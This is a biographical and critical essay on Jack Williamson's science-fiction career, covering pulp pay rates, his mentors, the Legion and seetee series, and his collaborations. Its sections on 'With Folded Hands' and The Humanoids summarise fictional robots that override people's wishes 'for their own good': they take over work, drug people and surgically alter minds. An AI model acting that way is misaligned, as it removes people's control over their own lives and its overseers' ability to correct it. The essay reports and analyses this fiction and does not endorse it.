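# Jack Williamson: A Career in Science Fiction, 1928–2006

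## Learning to write and sell for the pulp magazines, 1928–1937

Jack Williamson (1908–2006) was an American science fiction writer and professor of English who published fiction from 1928 until 2005. Readers remember him mainly for "With Folded Hands" and *The Humanoids*, stories from the late 1940s about robots that protect people until they have no freedom left. By then he had been writing professionally for nearly twenty years. He had learned the trade by writing for pulp magazines, which paid him half a cent or a cent a word.

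### The pulp market

A pulp was a cheap fiction magazine printed on rough paper. Flying Cars and Food Pills' *The Visionaries, Madmen, and Tinkerers Who Created the Future That Never Was* dates the format to December 1896, when the publisher Frank A. Munsey switched his all-fiction magazine *The Argosy* to pulp paper. Writers had to produce a lot to earn a living. William Wallace Cook wrote about 800,000 words in 1893, his first year in the trade, and earned $1,825, less than a quarter of a cent per word.

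Science fiction got its own pulp magazine in 1926, when Hugo Gernsback's company launched *Amazing Stories*. Gernsback called the genre "scientifiction" and promoted it as prophecy. He filled much of the early magazine with reprints of H. G. Wells, Jules Verne and Edgar Allan Poe. In 1928, a copy cost 25 cents and a year's subscription $2.50. According to Deep Cuts' *Deeper Cut*, Gernsback preferred to offer a sum per story rather than a rate per word, though his writers still calculated their earnings per word.

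By the early 1930s America had three science fiction magazines, *Amazing*, *Astounding* and *Wonder Stories*. Frederik Pohl, then a boy in Brooklyn and later Williamson's co-author, described the business in American Heritage's *Astounding Story* (2024). The three magazines together published a little under two million words a year. They normally paid half a cent a word, which came to less than $10,000 a year for all their writers combined. Many writers weren't paid until their story appeared, and some were never paid. Pohl thought even a successful writer could barely count on ten dollars a week.

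Pohl remembered the typical reader as a boy of about fifteen, though the magazines sold best near college campuses. In *Wonder's Child*, a 1983 interview with Tibbetts that shares its title with Williamson's memoir, Williamson more bluntly described the pulp audience as not very literate, not well off, almost adolescent and male. He thought this readership had shaped American science fiction, and that the genre had kept a better reputation in Europe because it never went through the pulps there.

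### From the farm to "The Metal Man"

Williamson's family reached eastern New Mexico by covered wagon in 1915 and took up a homestead too dry to farm well. His parents, both former teachers, taught him at home until he was twelve. He says in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) that he had six years of schooling in all before his first sale. The nearest neighbours were often miles away. To get through the farm work, he made up endless adventures with himself as the hero and told some of them to his brother and sisters.

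Williamson discovered *Amazing Stories* when it was a few months old. In one account, a friend lent him a copy; in another, he sent away for a free sample. Frank R. Paul's covers, which showed strange machines and spaceships, first attracted him. He and his sister scraped together the money for a subscription, and he decided almost at once to write for the magazine. He told McCaffery this was partly because he didn't know enough about anything else to write it. That explanation is a little too modest. The survey *The Early Jack Williamson* points out that his childhood on ranches had equipped him better than most pulp writers to write Westerns, but he had no wish to write them.

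Williamson trained with a mail-order course in fiction writing that his mother, who had wanted to be a writer herself, had bought for her own use. She encouraged him, but his father doubted that anyone could make a living that way, "with good reason", as Williamson said in 1976. For a year he composed stories in his head while he worked, then typed them on an uncle's old Remington. Science-Fantasy Review, a British magazine that profiled him in 1949, also mentions the typewriter's faded purple ribbon and a kerosene lamp, and gives the number of rejected stories as four.

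The fifth was "The Metal Man", which ran in *Amazing* in December 1928 and earned him $25, equivalent to 5,000 words at half a cent a word. Nobody had told him of the sale. According to Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*, he found out when he saw the issue on a magazine rack and recognised his hero on the cover.

The story opens with a chest that contains a metal statue and a letter. The statue is Thomas Kelvin, a geologist, and the letter explains how he turned to metal. He was looking for radium in Mexico when he flew over a crater ten miles wide, full of heavy green gas, and his plane sank into it. On the ground he found birds that had turned to metal, feather by feather, and then saw that his own fingernails were changing. The juice of some purple berries held off the change long enough for him to get past the crater's inhabitants, which were living crystals, and escape, but then the change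 came back. The plot is simple, but its one strong image sold the story. Editors liked to put Williamson's scenes on the cover. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Jack Williamson, 98; pioneer of science fiction* reports thirteen covers for his first twenty-one stories.

### "Scientifiction, Searchlight of Science"

Williamson's first professional publication was an essay, "Scientifiction, Searchlight of Science", which *Amazing Stories Quarterly* ran as a guest editorial a few months before his story "The Metal Man" appeared. The essay won him a $50 prize, twice what the story earned.

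Amazing Stories, the magazine's present-day successor, reprints long passages of the essay in *Amazing Histories, Fall 1928*. Williamson begins by arguing that science supplies facts and clues, to which scientifiction adds imagination, a quality he calls alien to science. The writer builds a thousand accumulated facts into a picture of past ages, from which the future of the human race may be foretold. Writers can also make vivid what scientists only allow to be possible. For example, a story can make life on other worlds seem real and suggest a ship that could go and look. Scientists may then build the ship, and the new facts they discover give writers more to work with. Williamson therefore compares scientifiction to a searchlight that goes ahead and shows science where to walk. He claims that "Science has made hardly a single step that scientifiction has not foretold." The essay ends with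 a vision of a human empire spread past a million suns, with disease and death conquered.

This was very close to what Gernsback himself preached. Williamson wanted to sell to him and so had every reason to write it, but he does seem to have meant it. The next year he entered another Gernsback contest with much the same argument and won an honourable mention but no money.

By the 1980s Williamson thought he had perhaps overstated his 1928 thesis. He still believed that science fiction should deal in what might be possible, and he hoped that some of his own work had helped its reputation for foresight. But he told McCaffery that the gift of prediction is easy to exaggerate, because once a story is under way, its characters and action matter more than the forecast. A writer who wants to surprise the reader may even pick the least probable event. The average author in the field, he said, is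 more a stage magician than a prophet. If he was right, the famous hits (Verne's submarine, Wells's atomic bomb) are poor evidence for the 1928 thesis, because a large body of stories written to surprise will contain some lucky guesses and a great many misses that nobody collects.

*Wonder Stories*, which Gernsback started after *Amazing*, advertised a staff of experts to check the science in its stories. As far as Williamson knew, none of them ever looked at any of his.

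### Merritt, Wells and Breuer

Williamson's early stories imitate A. Merritt, a newspaper editor who wrote lush fantasies about lost races and hidden worlds, and Williamson never pretended otherwise. He became infatuated with Merritt's *The Moon Pool* when *Amazing* reprinted it in 1927. His story "The Metal Man" shares its basic situation with Merritt's "The People of the Pit", an adventure among strange creatures in a volcanic crater. Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, December 1928* records that the magazine's own introduction compared "The Metal Man" to *The Moon Pool*, so readers at the time could hardly miss the debt.

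After the first part of "The Alien Intelligence" appeared in 1929, Merritt wrote to Williamson asking for a carbon copy of the rest rather than wait for the next issue. Williamson proposed a collaboration, and Merritt agreed. They planned a serial for *Argosy*, by then one of the top adventure pulps, about explorers in the deserts of Asia who find an enormous crystal that can think. Williamson wrote 20,000 words of *The Purple Mountain* over the four-day Thanksgiving recess in 1930. *Argosy* paid five or six cents a word, so those pages might have earned $1,000 or more, compared with $100 at the usual science fiction rate. Merritt replied that he had little time for fiction, and he never returned the manuscript.

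*The Early Jack Williamson* quotes Williamson's own explanation of what went wrong. He had never seen the Asian desert and had hardly read about it, his characters were so vague that he could not remember them afterwards, and he had been relying on Merritt.

Wells gave Williamson a different model from Merritt. Williamson's interviews disagree about when he discovered Wells, and in 1976 he put it as late as his college years. But his letter in the October 1927 *Amazing* praises *The War of the Worlds*, so he knew some Wells before he had sold anything. Wells's short stories came to matter most to him. He bought a collection and read them one at a time. He found them more intelligent and more realistic than Merritt's stories, and they depended on an idea, while Merritt's depended on style.

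Williamson admired Wells but needed help seeing what was wrong with his own drafts. He found a teacher in Miles J. Breuer, a physician in Lincoln, Nebraska, who wrote science fiction in his spare time. Williamson liked the workmanship of Breuer's stories and wrote to ask if he could become a sort of apprentice. They discussed ideas by letter, then Williamson sent outlines and drafts for Breuer to criticise and revise. They split the money equally. Breuer wanted believable people, a clear sense of reality and a meaningful theme, and he taught Williamson to curb what Williamson called his "tendencies toward wild melodrama and purple adjectives".

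Williamson and Breuer, who met once, in 1931, collaborated on two books. *The Girl from Mars* (1929) was a short story that Gernsback published as a separate booklet, possibly the first to carry the words "science fiction" on its cover. *The Birth of a New Republic*, which *Amazing Stories Quarterly* ran in its Winter 1931 issue, is a novel in which colonies on the Moon fight something like the American Revolution. *Williamson, Jack*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, credits Breuer with the ideas and Williamson with most of the writing, but Williamson told Science-Fantasy Review that he had done most of the plotting as well. He had no doubt that Breuer was the instructor and he was the student.

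Williamson was slow to apply Breuer's lessons. "The Stone from the Green Star" (1931), "The Lady of Light" (1932) and *Golden Blood*, a 1933 serial in the fantasy magazine *Weird Tales*, all came after his work with Breuer but still clearly show Merritt's influence. Some of his later discipline came from the market. Gernsback never told him how to improve a story, but *Astounding*, which started in 1930, had requirements. In *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* (Truesdale, 1976), Williamson listed them as a beginning, a middle and an end, characters with motives, and action that revealed those characters. He said the stories had the limitations of pulp fiction, but that he learned something from an editor who insisted on construction.

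### What the work paid

In the late 1940s, Williamson wrote in a passage quoted in Science-Fantasy Review that he had never managed much more than 100,000 words a year, and he gave McCaffery the same figure in the 1980s. At half a cent a word, he would have earned $500 a year, or just under ten dollars a week, which agrees with Pohl's estimate for a successful writer. At a cent a word, which Williamson called doing pretty well, he would have earned $1,000 a year, or about nineteen dollars a week. These are upper limits because he would have earned that much only if he sold every word and every magazine paid.

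Over the years Gernsback bought perhaps 250,000 words from Williamson, two and a half years' work, worth $1,250 at half a cent a word. By Williamson's account, Gernsback paid for the first few stories at that rate or a little below it, then stopped. Williamson got the rest only after a lawyer connected with the American Fiction Guild, a writers' association, pursued it. He gathered that other writers had similar trouble. Davin's *The Facts in the Matter of Hugo Gernsback and Stanley G. Weinbaum* disputes the widespread story that Gernsback paid Weinbaum, another of his authors, nothing, citing an interview with Weinbaum's widow and surviving business records.

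Williamson reckoned that his published work came from "probably less than half" of his working days. He spent the rest on stories that he couldn't finish or that came out wrong, often for reasons he couldn't identify. If he worked 300 days a year, his 100,000 words came from fewer than 150 of them, at about 670 words a day. Spread over all 300 days, his income was $1.67 a day at the lower rate per word and $3.33 at the higher.

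This was tolerable for a student. His father had managed to send him to college, and his stories soon paid his way. But he measured himself against Max Brand, a pulp writer who could produce four or five thousand good words a day and a million or more a year. Williamson had matched that pace for four days while writing *The Purple Mountain*, but nothing had come of it. In 1936 he began a year of psychoanalysis, partly, he said, because he kept starting stories he could not finish.

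### *The Legion of Space*

Williamson was always open about the simple formula behind the book that made his name in this period. At the University of New Mexico he heard George St Clair lecture on the Great Books. St Clair remarked that Henryk Sienkiewicz, the Polish author of *Quo Vadis*, had built historical novels by taking the heroes of Dumas's *The Three Musketeers* and adding Shakespeare's Falstaff, the fat, drunken, talkative knight of the *Henry IV* plays. Williamson thought the same combination would work for science fiction. He knew the Dumas nearly by heart but did not know Falstaff, so he read the character's speeches in a couple of the plays.

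Williamson borrowed Dumas's pattern of three comrades joined by a fourth. Jay Kalam, Hal Samdu and Giles Habibula are soldiers of the Legion, the Solar System's military and police force in the thirtieth century, and John Ulnar joins them. Giles is the Falstaff figure, a drunk and former criminal who can open any lock. Williamson also kept the royal intrigue. The Legion has overthrown a dynasty of emperors, whose heirs want the throne back and ally with the Medusae, huge floating aliens from a dying planet of Barnard's Star. The Medusae then turn on their partners and try to take the Solar System for themselves.

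Williamson added a weapon called AKKA, which can erase any object from the universe, even a planet. Only one person at a time holds the secret, always a woman, and the present keeper is Aladoree Anthar. The fate of a species depends on who controls her and what she knows, so four men with no army can affect it. But a weapon that strong should end any war almost at once. In the first book, the enemy tries to steal it. For the sequel, Williamson invented opponents made of energy, whom AKKA cannot harm, and the plot comes to depend on Giles, the comic relief, who saves the day by picking his way into a locked chamber.

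Williamson sent the story to *Astounding* because he was desperate for money and the magazine, recently restarted under a new publisher, paid promptly when most pulps were slow. He sent shorter pieces first, then submitted *The Legion of Space* when he learned that the magazine would take novels as serials. It ran in six parts from April to September 1934. The contents page of Astounding (1934) advertised it in May as "Three Musketeers of the Solar System!", so the editors saw no need to hide the borrowing either. When *The Cometeers* followed in 1936, Astounding (1936) promoted it with the return of one character: "Giles Habibula once again roams the spaceways". *One Against the Legion* completed the original run in 1939.

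Critics have been fairly consistent about the weaknesses of Williamson's early work. McCaffery calls it adolescent adventure, full of inconsistencies and often one-dimensional characters, though he credits the Legion stories with good pacing and vivid worlds. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the series probably the best of Williamson's pre-war fiction. It rates him well below E. E. "Doc" Smith, the leading writer of space opera, at conveying sheer size, but much better at writing people. In 1961 the historian Sam Moskowitz went further and called him a pioneer of characterisation in a field that had almost none.

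Most of the praise for Williamson's gift for character is about Giles, so it is consistent with the criticism that his characters were one-dimensional. Giles outshines the other three so much that he took over the stories he appeared in. Later writers copied him, and Poul Anderson's merchant Nicholas van Rijn is one example. Williamson admitted that he had grown up so far from other people that he knew little about different kinds of them, and that this showed in his early work. Basing Giles on Shakespeare's Falstaff was a sensible way around the problem. Williamson claimed no credit for inventing Giles, and traced the type back past Falstaff to the drunken soldiers of Roman comedy.

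He returned to the series once more in *The Queen of the Legion* (1983), which takes place after the Legion has disbanded and brings Giles back again. The Encyclopedia's critic found it significantly less energetic than the originals. Williamson, then seventy-five, told Tibbetts that year that he still found something wonderful about Giles but didn't know how to describe it.

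## Writing for John W. Campbell, 1938–1951

Street & Smith appointed John W. Campbell editor of *Astounding* in September 1937. He kept the job until his death thirty-four years later, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr*. Williamson, two years older than Campbell, was already a regular author there and had written *The Legion of Space*. Campbell soon brought in newcomers. EPFL's *John W. Campbell* lists the first stories of A. E. van Vogt, Robert A. Heinlein and Theodore Sturgeon in three successive issues of 1939. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Williamson, then thirty-one, as "suddenly an old-timer" in the new era.

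### How Campbell edited

Campbell wrote his authors long letters of criticism with specific suggestions, which Gernsback had never done for Williamson. He also gave them ideas. Literary Hub's *The Man Who Made Science Fiction What It Is Today* describes him as a would-be inventor who treated the pulps as a laboratory and handed out entire plots. In a January 1940 letter reprinted by Baen, Campbell asked Heinlein to consider an idea, explaining that he had picked him because some writers could develop another person's idea with enthusiasm and "some definitely can't".

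Writers were free to refuse Campbell's suggestions. File 770 quotes a novelist who called his first five or six books "a sort of collaboration with John" but said Campbell never gave him orders. Poul Anderson compared lunch with Campbell to two people throwing manhole covers at each other.

Williamson found Campbell remarkably generous and sensitive. He knew Campbell wanted fiction with a basis in science and a generally positive attitude to technology. Campbell nevertheless bought "With Folded Hands," which lacked that positive attitude.

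Campbell started a fantasy magazine, *Unknown*, in 1939 for stories that did not fit *Astounding*. Wartime paper shortages ended it after four years. Williamson sold him *The Reign of Wizardry*, which the magazine serialized in the spring of 1940, and then *Darker Than You Think*.

### *The Legion of Time*, "Breakdown" and *Darker Than You Think*

Williamson changed gradually. *The Legion of Time*, which *Astounding* serialised from May to July 1938, shares only a similar title and much the same swagger with the Legion of Space. Two possible futures, Jonbar and Gyronchi, fight each other through time because only one can come to exist. The outcome depends on whether a small boy named John Barr picks up a magnet or a pebble. The magnet starts him on the course that leads to Jonbar, but if he chooses the pebble, he grows up to live an unremarkable life and Gyronchi follows. Science fiction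 readers still use "Jonbar point" for a tiny event that decides between two histories.

The idea for "Breakdown" came from Williamson's reading of Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* and several volumes of Arnold Toynbee. Both historians argued that civilisations have regular and roughly predictable lifetimes. If they were right, a writer could forecast a future history, so Williamson wrote about the decline and fall of a civilisation that did not exist yet. He reasoned that people who never tire of the fall of Rome would respond even more strongly to the fall of their own world.

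*Darker Than You Think* ran in *Unknown* in December 1940, and Williamson expanded it into a book in 1948. Its werewolves are genetic throwbacks to a species related to *Homo sapiens*, so the story has a scientific rationale even though it appeared in a fantasy magazine. The hero, Will Barbee, falls under the spell of April Bell, who turns into a wolf at night and leads him running through the woods.

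Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote the novel while he was in psychoanalysis. He had a first year of analysis in 1936–37 and a second in 1940–41. His analyst had told him to stop reading Freud, and he did, so he was not trying to write a Freudian novel. But he had been trying to live by reason and in defiance of emotion, and under analysis he was coming to respect his emotions. He thought he had dramatised that change in the novel without planning to. The novel also contains a psychologist who is "very definitely not a hero", which Williamson attributed to unconscious feelings about an analyst he liked.

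### The seetee stories

By Williamson's own account, the seetee stories began when he visited Campbell and proposed a series about planetary engineers who would "terraform" new planets. Campbell suggested that some of these worlds could be made of contraterrene matter, or antimatter, and followed up with long letters about how it would behave. He argued, for example, that it would not run backwards in time.

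Higgins's *Antimatter's science fiction debut* describes how Campbell came to offer Williamson the idea of contraterrene mining. Antimatter is made of particles with charges opposite to those of ordinary matter, and when the two touch they destroy each other and release radiation. The physicist Vladimir Rojansky coined the term "contraterrene" for it in 1935, and in 1940 he speculated that some comets might be made of it. In February 1941 Lincoln LaPaz, a meteor specialist, suggested that it might explain large craters where nobody could find meteorite fragments. Other scientists scoffed, but the argument reached the newspapers. Campbell then imagined miners hunting contraterrene asteroids for their energy. He offered the idea to Heinlein, who turned it down, and then to Williamson.

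The two accounts differ on who approached whom, and perhaps on who first thought of the miners, but they are compatible if Campbell was still looking for a writer when Williamson proposed writing about engineers. In both, Campbell contributed the idea of antimatter, and nobody disputes that Williamson contributed the terraforming.

Williamson wrote the first story, "Collision Orbit", in a small unpainted cabin on the family ranch as the winter of 1941 began, according to Symmetry's *Contraterrene matter* (2008). It appeared in July 1942 under the name Will Stewart, which he took from his full name, John Stewart Williamson. Oikofuge's blog essay on the series, *Jack Williamson*, explains that pen names let an editor run two stories by one author in the same issue. "Minus Sign" followed in November and "Opposites—React!" early in 1943.

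The hero of "Collision Orbit" is an engineer, Jim Drake. About forty years before the story, the young Drake was hired to terraform Obania, an asteroid two kilometres in diameter, by the man who first claimed it. Drake sank a shaft to the centre and installed a generator of "paragravity", a fictional force that holds people and air to the surface. He made oxygen and water from minerals in the rock, and released gases to trap the Sun's faint heat.

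In the story, Drake is trying to get power from seetee. The corporation Interplanet controls the asteroids and the atomic power they run on, and a cheap new source of energy would end that control. Drake can't touch seetee, but he can hold it with magnets. To process it, he and his partners will need machines made of seetee and a way to anchor them to a workshop made of ordinary matter. Much of the series is about how to make the first such anchor.

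The physics was shakier than the engineering. In one of the early stories, a character tests a lump of metal for antimatter by poking it with a long wire and watching for a blue flash. A speck of antimatter the weight of a pollen grain would explode with the force of a stick of dynamite. Campbell printed the scene despite his letters on the subject. Williamson corrected it when he combined the three stories into the novel *Seetee Ship* (1951), in which the character fires a single alpha particle at the target and looks for gamma rays.

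*Seetee Shock*, serialized in 1949 and published as a book in 1950, picks up the plot a few years later, when seetee power and seetee bombs are both nearly ready. Williamson wrote it after Hiroshima, and its hero has a fatal dose of radiation and a few days to finish the work. The Encyclopedia's critic finds the series smoother than Williamson's earlier fiction but still old-fashioned, with plenty of action and "little insight". It did well enough to lead to a newspaper comic strip. It was not quite the first fiction about antimatter, and Higgins later told SFFaudio's *Author Pages* that the headline on his own article was wrong to say it was.

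### "With Folded Hands"

Williamson served as an Army Air Forces weatherman in the Second World War and spent its last three months in the Pacific. He wrote "With Folded Hands" soon afterwards, when the atomic bomb had given people reason to fear that well-intentioned inventions might end in disaster.

The story grew from an abandoned fragment in which an astronaut travels with a robot that gravity, radiation and extreme temperatures cannot hurt. Rereading it, Williamson saw how inferior the man was to his machine. He wrote down a theme, that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive", and built a story to express it. He usually worked this way, and told McCaffery that he needed the theme before he could look for a plot. Campbell had no part in developing the story and saw it only when it was finished. *Astounding* ran it in July 1947.

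Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* summarises the opening, in which Underhill, who sells clumsy household robots in a town called Two Rivers, finds that a new shop has opened with sleek black humanoids that will put him out of business. His wife has meanwhile taken in a sick old lodger named Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids on a distant planet, Wing IV, after weapons based on his earlier discoveries had killed most of the people there. He gave them a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm". Following it, they take over any work or pastime that might hurt somebody and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Sledge tries and fails to destroy the machine on Wing IV that controls them. Underhill, terrified of the operation, assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy and sits back with nothing left to do.

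Much later, Williamson found another source for the story in his infancy. He spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and she apparently kept him in it long after he needed to get out and crawl. He said this left him with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", directed at people he could not hate because he loved them.

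Williamson's explanation is persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than the fragment and the notes. Nobody remembers much from before the age of three, and his "apparently" suggests that he was relying on what his family had told him. He reached this reading long after the event, as a convinced Freudian, and gave it when McCaffery asked him about mothers and children. It does explain the story's tone, and why Williamson wrote about a perfectly destructive machine that fusses when he could easily have written about a weapon.

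### *The Humanoids* and its ending

The sequel was Campbell's idea. He had become interested in Joseph Rhine's studies of telepathy and other supposed psychic powers at Duke University, and suggested that Williamson look into them. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and for a few days half believed that such powers might be real and have practical uses. The sequel ran from March to May 1948 as "... And Searching Mind", and Simon and Schuster published a revised version as *The Humanoids* in 1949.

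About ninety years after the events of "With Folded Hands", the humanoids reach the planet of Clay Forester, a physicist in charge of a secret weapon. They stop his research because they consider it too dangerous, and they drug his bored wife into contentment. Forester joins a group of rebels with psychic powers, including Jane Carter, a girl who can teleport. He and Jane set out for Wing IV to change the Prime Directive, but the humanoids are already building a machine that will also control psychic forces. They capture Forester and alter his mind. When he wakes thirty years later, he can't understand why he resisted them.

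Campbell supplied the idea of giving people psychic powers, but Williamson was partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy a perfect machine. He therefore planned for the humanoids to acquire the powers themselves and use them to brainwash humanity completely. The ending would be tragic, but the reader would see it through the eyes of victims who thought they were happy.

Few readers understood the ending as Williamson intended. He collected reviews from probably fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers interpreted it the same way. Decades later, McCaffery asked him whether Campbell had inspired the defeat of the robots by psychic powers, but Williamson had intended the exact reverse. The Encyclopedia's critic suggests that the humanoids may be contriving to push people beyond their present condition.

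The novel's ending is ambiguous because of its point of view. In "With Folded Hands", Underhill still has his own mind when he tells the humanoids that he is happy, so the reader knows he is lying. By the last pages of the novel, Forester no longer has his own mind, and he sincerely reports that all is well. The reader has very little other evidence for deciding whether to believe him. Williamson told Tibbetts in 1983 that the ambiguity was "not really bad", though he felt that "With Folded Hands" had said the same thing more effectively. He told McCaffery that the ending was unsatisfactory. The shorter story was his favourite of all his work because it had come out exactly as he wanted, but the novel outsold everything else he wrote.

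*The Humanoids* also found readers among artificial intelligence researchers. Frederik Pohl reported in 1978 that Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had asked to meet Williamson and had called the novel the best nontechnical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

Williamson tried an alternative ending in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), set in the far future at the edge of the Galaxy. The Encyclopedia's critic thinks he lost more than he gained. The humanoids now impose happiness on everyone, but the reader cannot feel it, and the doubt that made the earlier book interesting is gone.

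By then Williamson was interpreting his robots more broadly. He told Tibbetts that they were "a sort of metaphor for society", which limits the individual more and more as technology comes to drive it, and that the story was about something he thought was really happening. He agreed when McCaffery suggested that seat belts and urine tests were examples of such limits. But he didn't conclude that people should escape from society, and said that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. The metaphor also leaves out part of the plot of "With Folded Hands". Societies usually restrain people for the sake of other people, while the humanoids constantly and without tiring restrain each person for that person's own good.

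### Was earlier science fiction a cheerleader?

James Frenkel, Williamson's longtime editor, told the Los Angeles Times that *The Humanoids* was a turning point. Before it, he said, science fiction had been "a cheerleader for science and technology" and had not, for the most part, dwelt on the dangers.

Wells wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Island of Doctor Moreau* in the 1890s, and Gernsback later reprinted Wells in *Amazing*. Williamson found it strange that Gernsback, who preached progress, kept publishing stories critical of it. In 1976 he told Truesdale that Gernsback "did publish a lot of pessimistic stories".

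Campbell's own fiction is a second objection. He published *The Last Evolution* in August 1932, five years before he became an editor (Campbell, 1932). It describes a future in which machines think and work entirely on their own. Most people have become useless and fill their time with games and mock battles. The human population has fallen from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million by 2500. Then aliens invade and start killing the rest. The machines redesign themselves to fight back, and in a late scene two men are the only people left with them in the solar system. The narrator is a machine, looking back after humanity has died out.

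Campbell's story resembles "With Folded Hands", but its warning is of a different kind. His machines are loyal friends who forbid nothing, and the aliens do the killing. People in his story become idle because they no longer need to work, whereas Williamson's humanoids force people to be idle.

*Astounding* had also printed frightening stories about technology before 1947. Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", about an atomic bomb, brought a War Department investigator to the magazine in 1944, and File 770 notes that Campbell had already been running fiction about atomic weapons for some time.

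Frenkel's "for the most part" is probably fair to the American magazines, and Williamson remembered the 1920s and 1930s as a time when people thought technology was wonderful. The "turning point" is harder to defend. If one story marked it, "With Folded Hands" is the better candidate, since it appeared two years before the book. Williamson also said that the bomb had already spread the fear that led to this story.

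### Three coinages

Admirers often credit Williamson with inventing "terraforming", "genetic engineering" and "psionics". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *terraform* entry gives the earliest use its contributors have found. Readers are invited to submit older examples, so any first citation there is provisional.

Williamson has a good claim to having coined "terraforming." The dictionary cites both the verb and the noun from "Collision Orbit" in July 1942, seven years before the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example of the noun. Williamson also remembered that he had taken the idea to Campbell.

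Williamson made the first known use of "genetic engineering" in fiction, but he did not coin the term. The novel usually cited is *Dragon's Island* (1951), in which a character expects to find a laboratory full of genetic engineering apparatus. Several reviewers that year credited him with the term, but the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for it also quotes a 1949 article in *Science* and a 1934 paper by the geneticist Timofeev-Resovskij, *The experimental production of mutations*. Timofeev-Resovskij used the phrase for making new genotypes and races, which is close enough to the modern meaning that Williamson didn't give the phrase a new sense either.

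Williamson seems to have suspected this. In the 1980s he told McCaffery that he hesitated to claim he had coined the term, though he could not recall seeing it before he used it. He was more confident in 1999, when he told the magazine *Interzone* that, as far as the editors of *Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* knew, he was the first to use it. He explained that he had sent them pages from *Dragon's Island*.

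"Psionics", the study or use of psychic powers, first appears in Williamson's story "The Greatest Invention" in July 1951, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *psionics* entry. He had used the adjective "psionic" in March, for a device that translates alien speech. Both stories ran in *Astounding*, and Campbell had been urging Williamson to write about psychic powers for at least three years, so the word could have originated in their discussions. Rhine never used the word. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Psionics* entry, Campbell took up psionics enthusiastically and later promoted the "Hieronymus machine", a device that supposedly joined psychic powers to electronics, as genuine.

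## From stalled writer to professor of English, 1950–1977

After *Dragon's Island* (1951), Williamson published no wholly new solo novel until *Bright New Universe* (1967). The solo novels in between were old magazine serials in book form or reworkings of earlier stories. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes this as a writer's block that began in the early 1950s and lasted, to some degree, for more than two decades.

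During his block, Williamson could still start books but had trouble finishing them, as he had in the 1930s. Two novels, "Star of Empire" and *The Conquest of the Abyss*, had each stalled at around a hundred pages. He sensed that "Star of Empire" was going badly but couldn't tell why, and he put it away for nearly ten years.

Around 1950 he also began to lose confidence. He told Tibbetts that the new writers seemed "smarter and better educated" than he was, and that he sometimes felt more than a little out of the game. He had left two colleges without a degree. His fear of the newcomers explains why he went back to college, but not why he had abandoned "Star of Empire" years earlier, in the early 1940s.

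### *Beyond Mars*

A newspaper reviewer wrote that *Seetee Ship* was only marginally better than a comic strip. According to Comics Review's *Beyond Mars volumes 1 & 2* (2010), this prompted the editor of a rival paper, the New York *Sunday News*, to hire Williamson to write a strip. The paper's circulation was falling as television spread, and Williamson told Truesdale that the people there wanted an answer to TV.

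*Beyond Mars* shares its universe with the seetee stories. It takes place in 2191 around Brooklyn Rock, a commercial space station bored into an asteroid. Lee Elias drew the strip, and Chester Gould, the creator of *Dick Tracy*, advised him and Williamson early on.

Sources disagree about when the strip ran. The biographical entry *Williamson, Jack 1908-* gives 1953–56, but Williamson said 1952 to 1955. Comics Review gives 17 February 1952 to 13 May 1955, but the end date can't be right, because the strip ran on Sundays and 13 May was a Friday. The publisher's description on Whakoom's *Beyond Mars* page lists 161 strips. The 161st Sunday, counting from the first date, was 13 March 1955, so "May" is probably a slip for "March". The last strip may have appeared a week after that, because a later edition added one missing from the first complete collection.

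Williamson wrote in Portales, New Mexico, and mailed his material to Elias in New York. He told McCaffery that the distance became a problem. The editor objected to some of his ideas and Elias said he couldn't draw others, so Williamson was constantly compromising. He later had much the same difficulty with television. *Star Trek* bought "With Folded Hands", and he worked on the script for a long time with A. E. van Vogt. Gene Roddenberry, the show's creator, liked the last version, but somebody at the network turned it down. Williamson decided that nobody could write successfully for television from Portales, because a writer had to be where the shows were made to know which effects and actors were available.

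The strip did not save the paper's circulation. "They killed it," Williamson said. No other newspaper carried the strip, so it depended entirely on the *Sunday News*, as the blog J.B. Spins (2026) points out. It had paid him every week for three years. Before that, apart from a job in 1947 as wire editor of the Portales newspaper, he had lived mostly on irregular cheques from magazines. The regular money "spoiled me, I suppose", he said, and its loss distressed him.

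### Finishing books with Gunn and Pohl

James Gunn, a new writer from Kansas City, met Williamson in the registration line at the 1952 World Science Fiction Convention. Gunn recalled in Locus' *James Gunn* (2018) that he had been so isolated at home that he had never seen another science fiction writer, but he recognised Williamson's face when he looked behind him. When they met again in 1953, Williamson mentioned "Star of Empire", a sequel to "Breakdown", his story about the fall of a future civilisation.

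According to Gnome Press' *48. Star Bridge*, Gunn received about 50 pages of manuscript and 150 pages of notes on background and characters. Williamson remembered the manuscript as longer, perhaps 100 pages. They replotted the whole book, mostly from Gunn's suggestions. Gunn then wrote a new draft, and Williamson proposed minor revisions. Williamson took credit for the premise and credited Gunn with most of the characters, plot, background and style. By then he had studied linguistics, and he used Noam Chomsky's terms to say that the deep structure was his and the surface structure Gunn's.

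The result was *Star Bridge* (1955), in which a soldier of fortune, Alan Horn, sets out to destroy a company that rules the known worlds. Only the company knows the secret of the Tubes, cylinders of energy that shorten the distance between stars. Gunn wrote ten pages a day and rewrote each once, which let him finish a novel in three months. He and Williamson each earned $250 from *Star Bridge* before the agent's commission. Hans Stefan Santesson, reviewing it in *Fantastic Universe*, found it fast-moving but "subtly disappointing", and the Encyclopedia's critic considers it no more than competent. Gunn said the great reviews came ten years later, with a reprint, and that he eventually discovered the book had become a classic.

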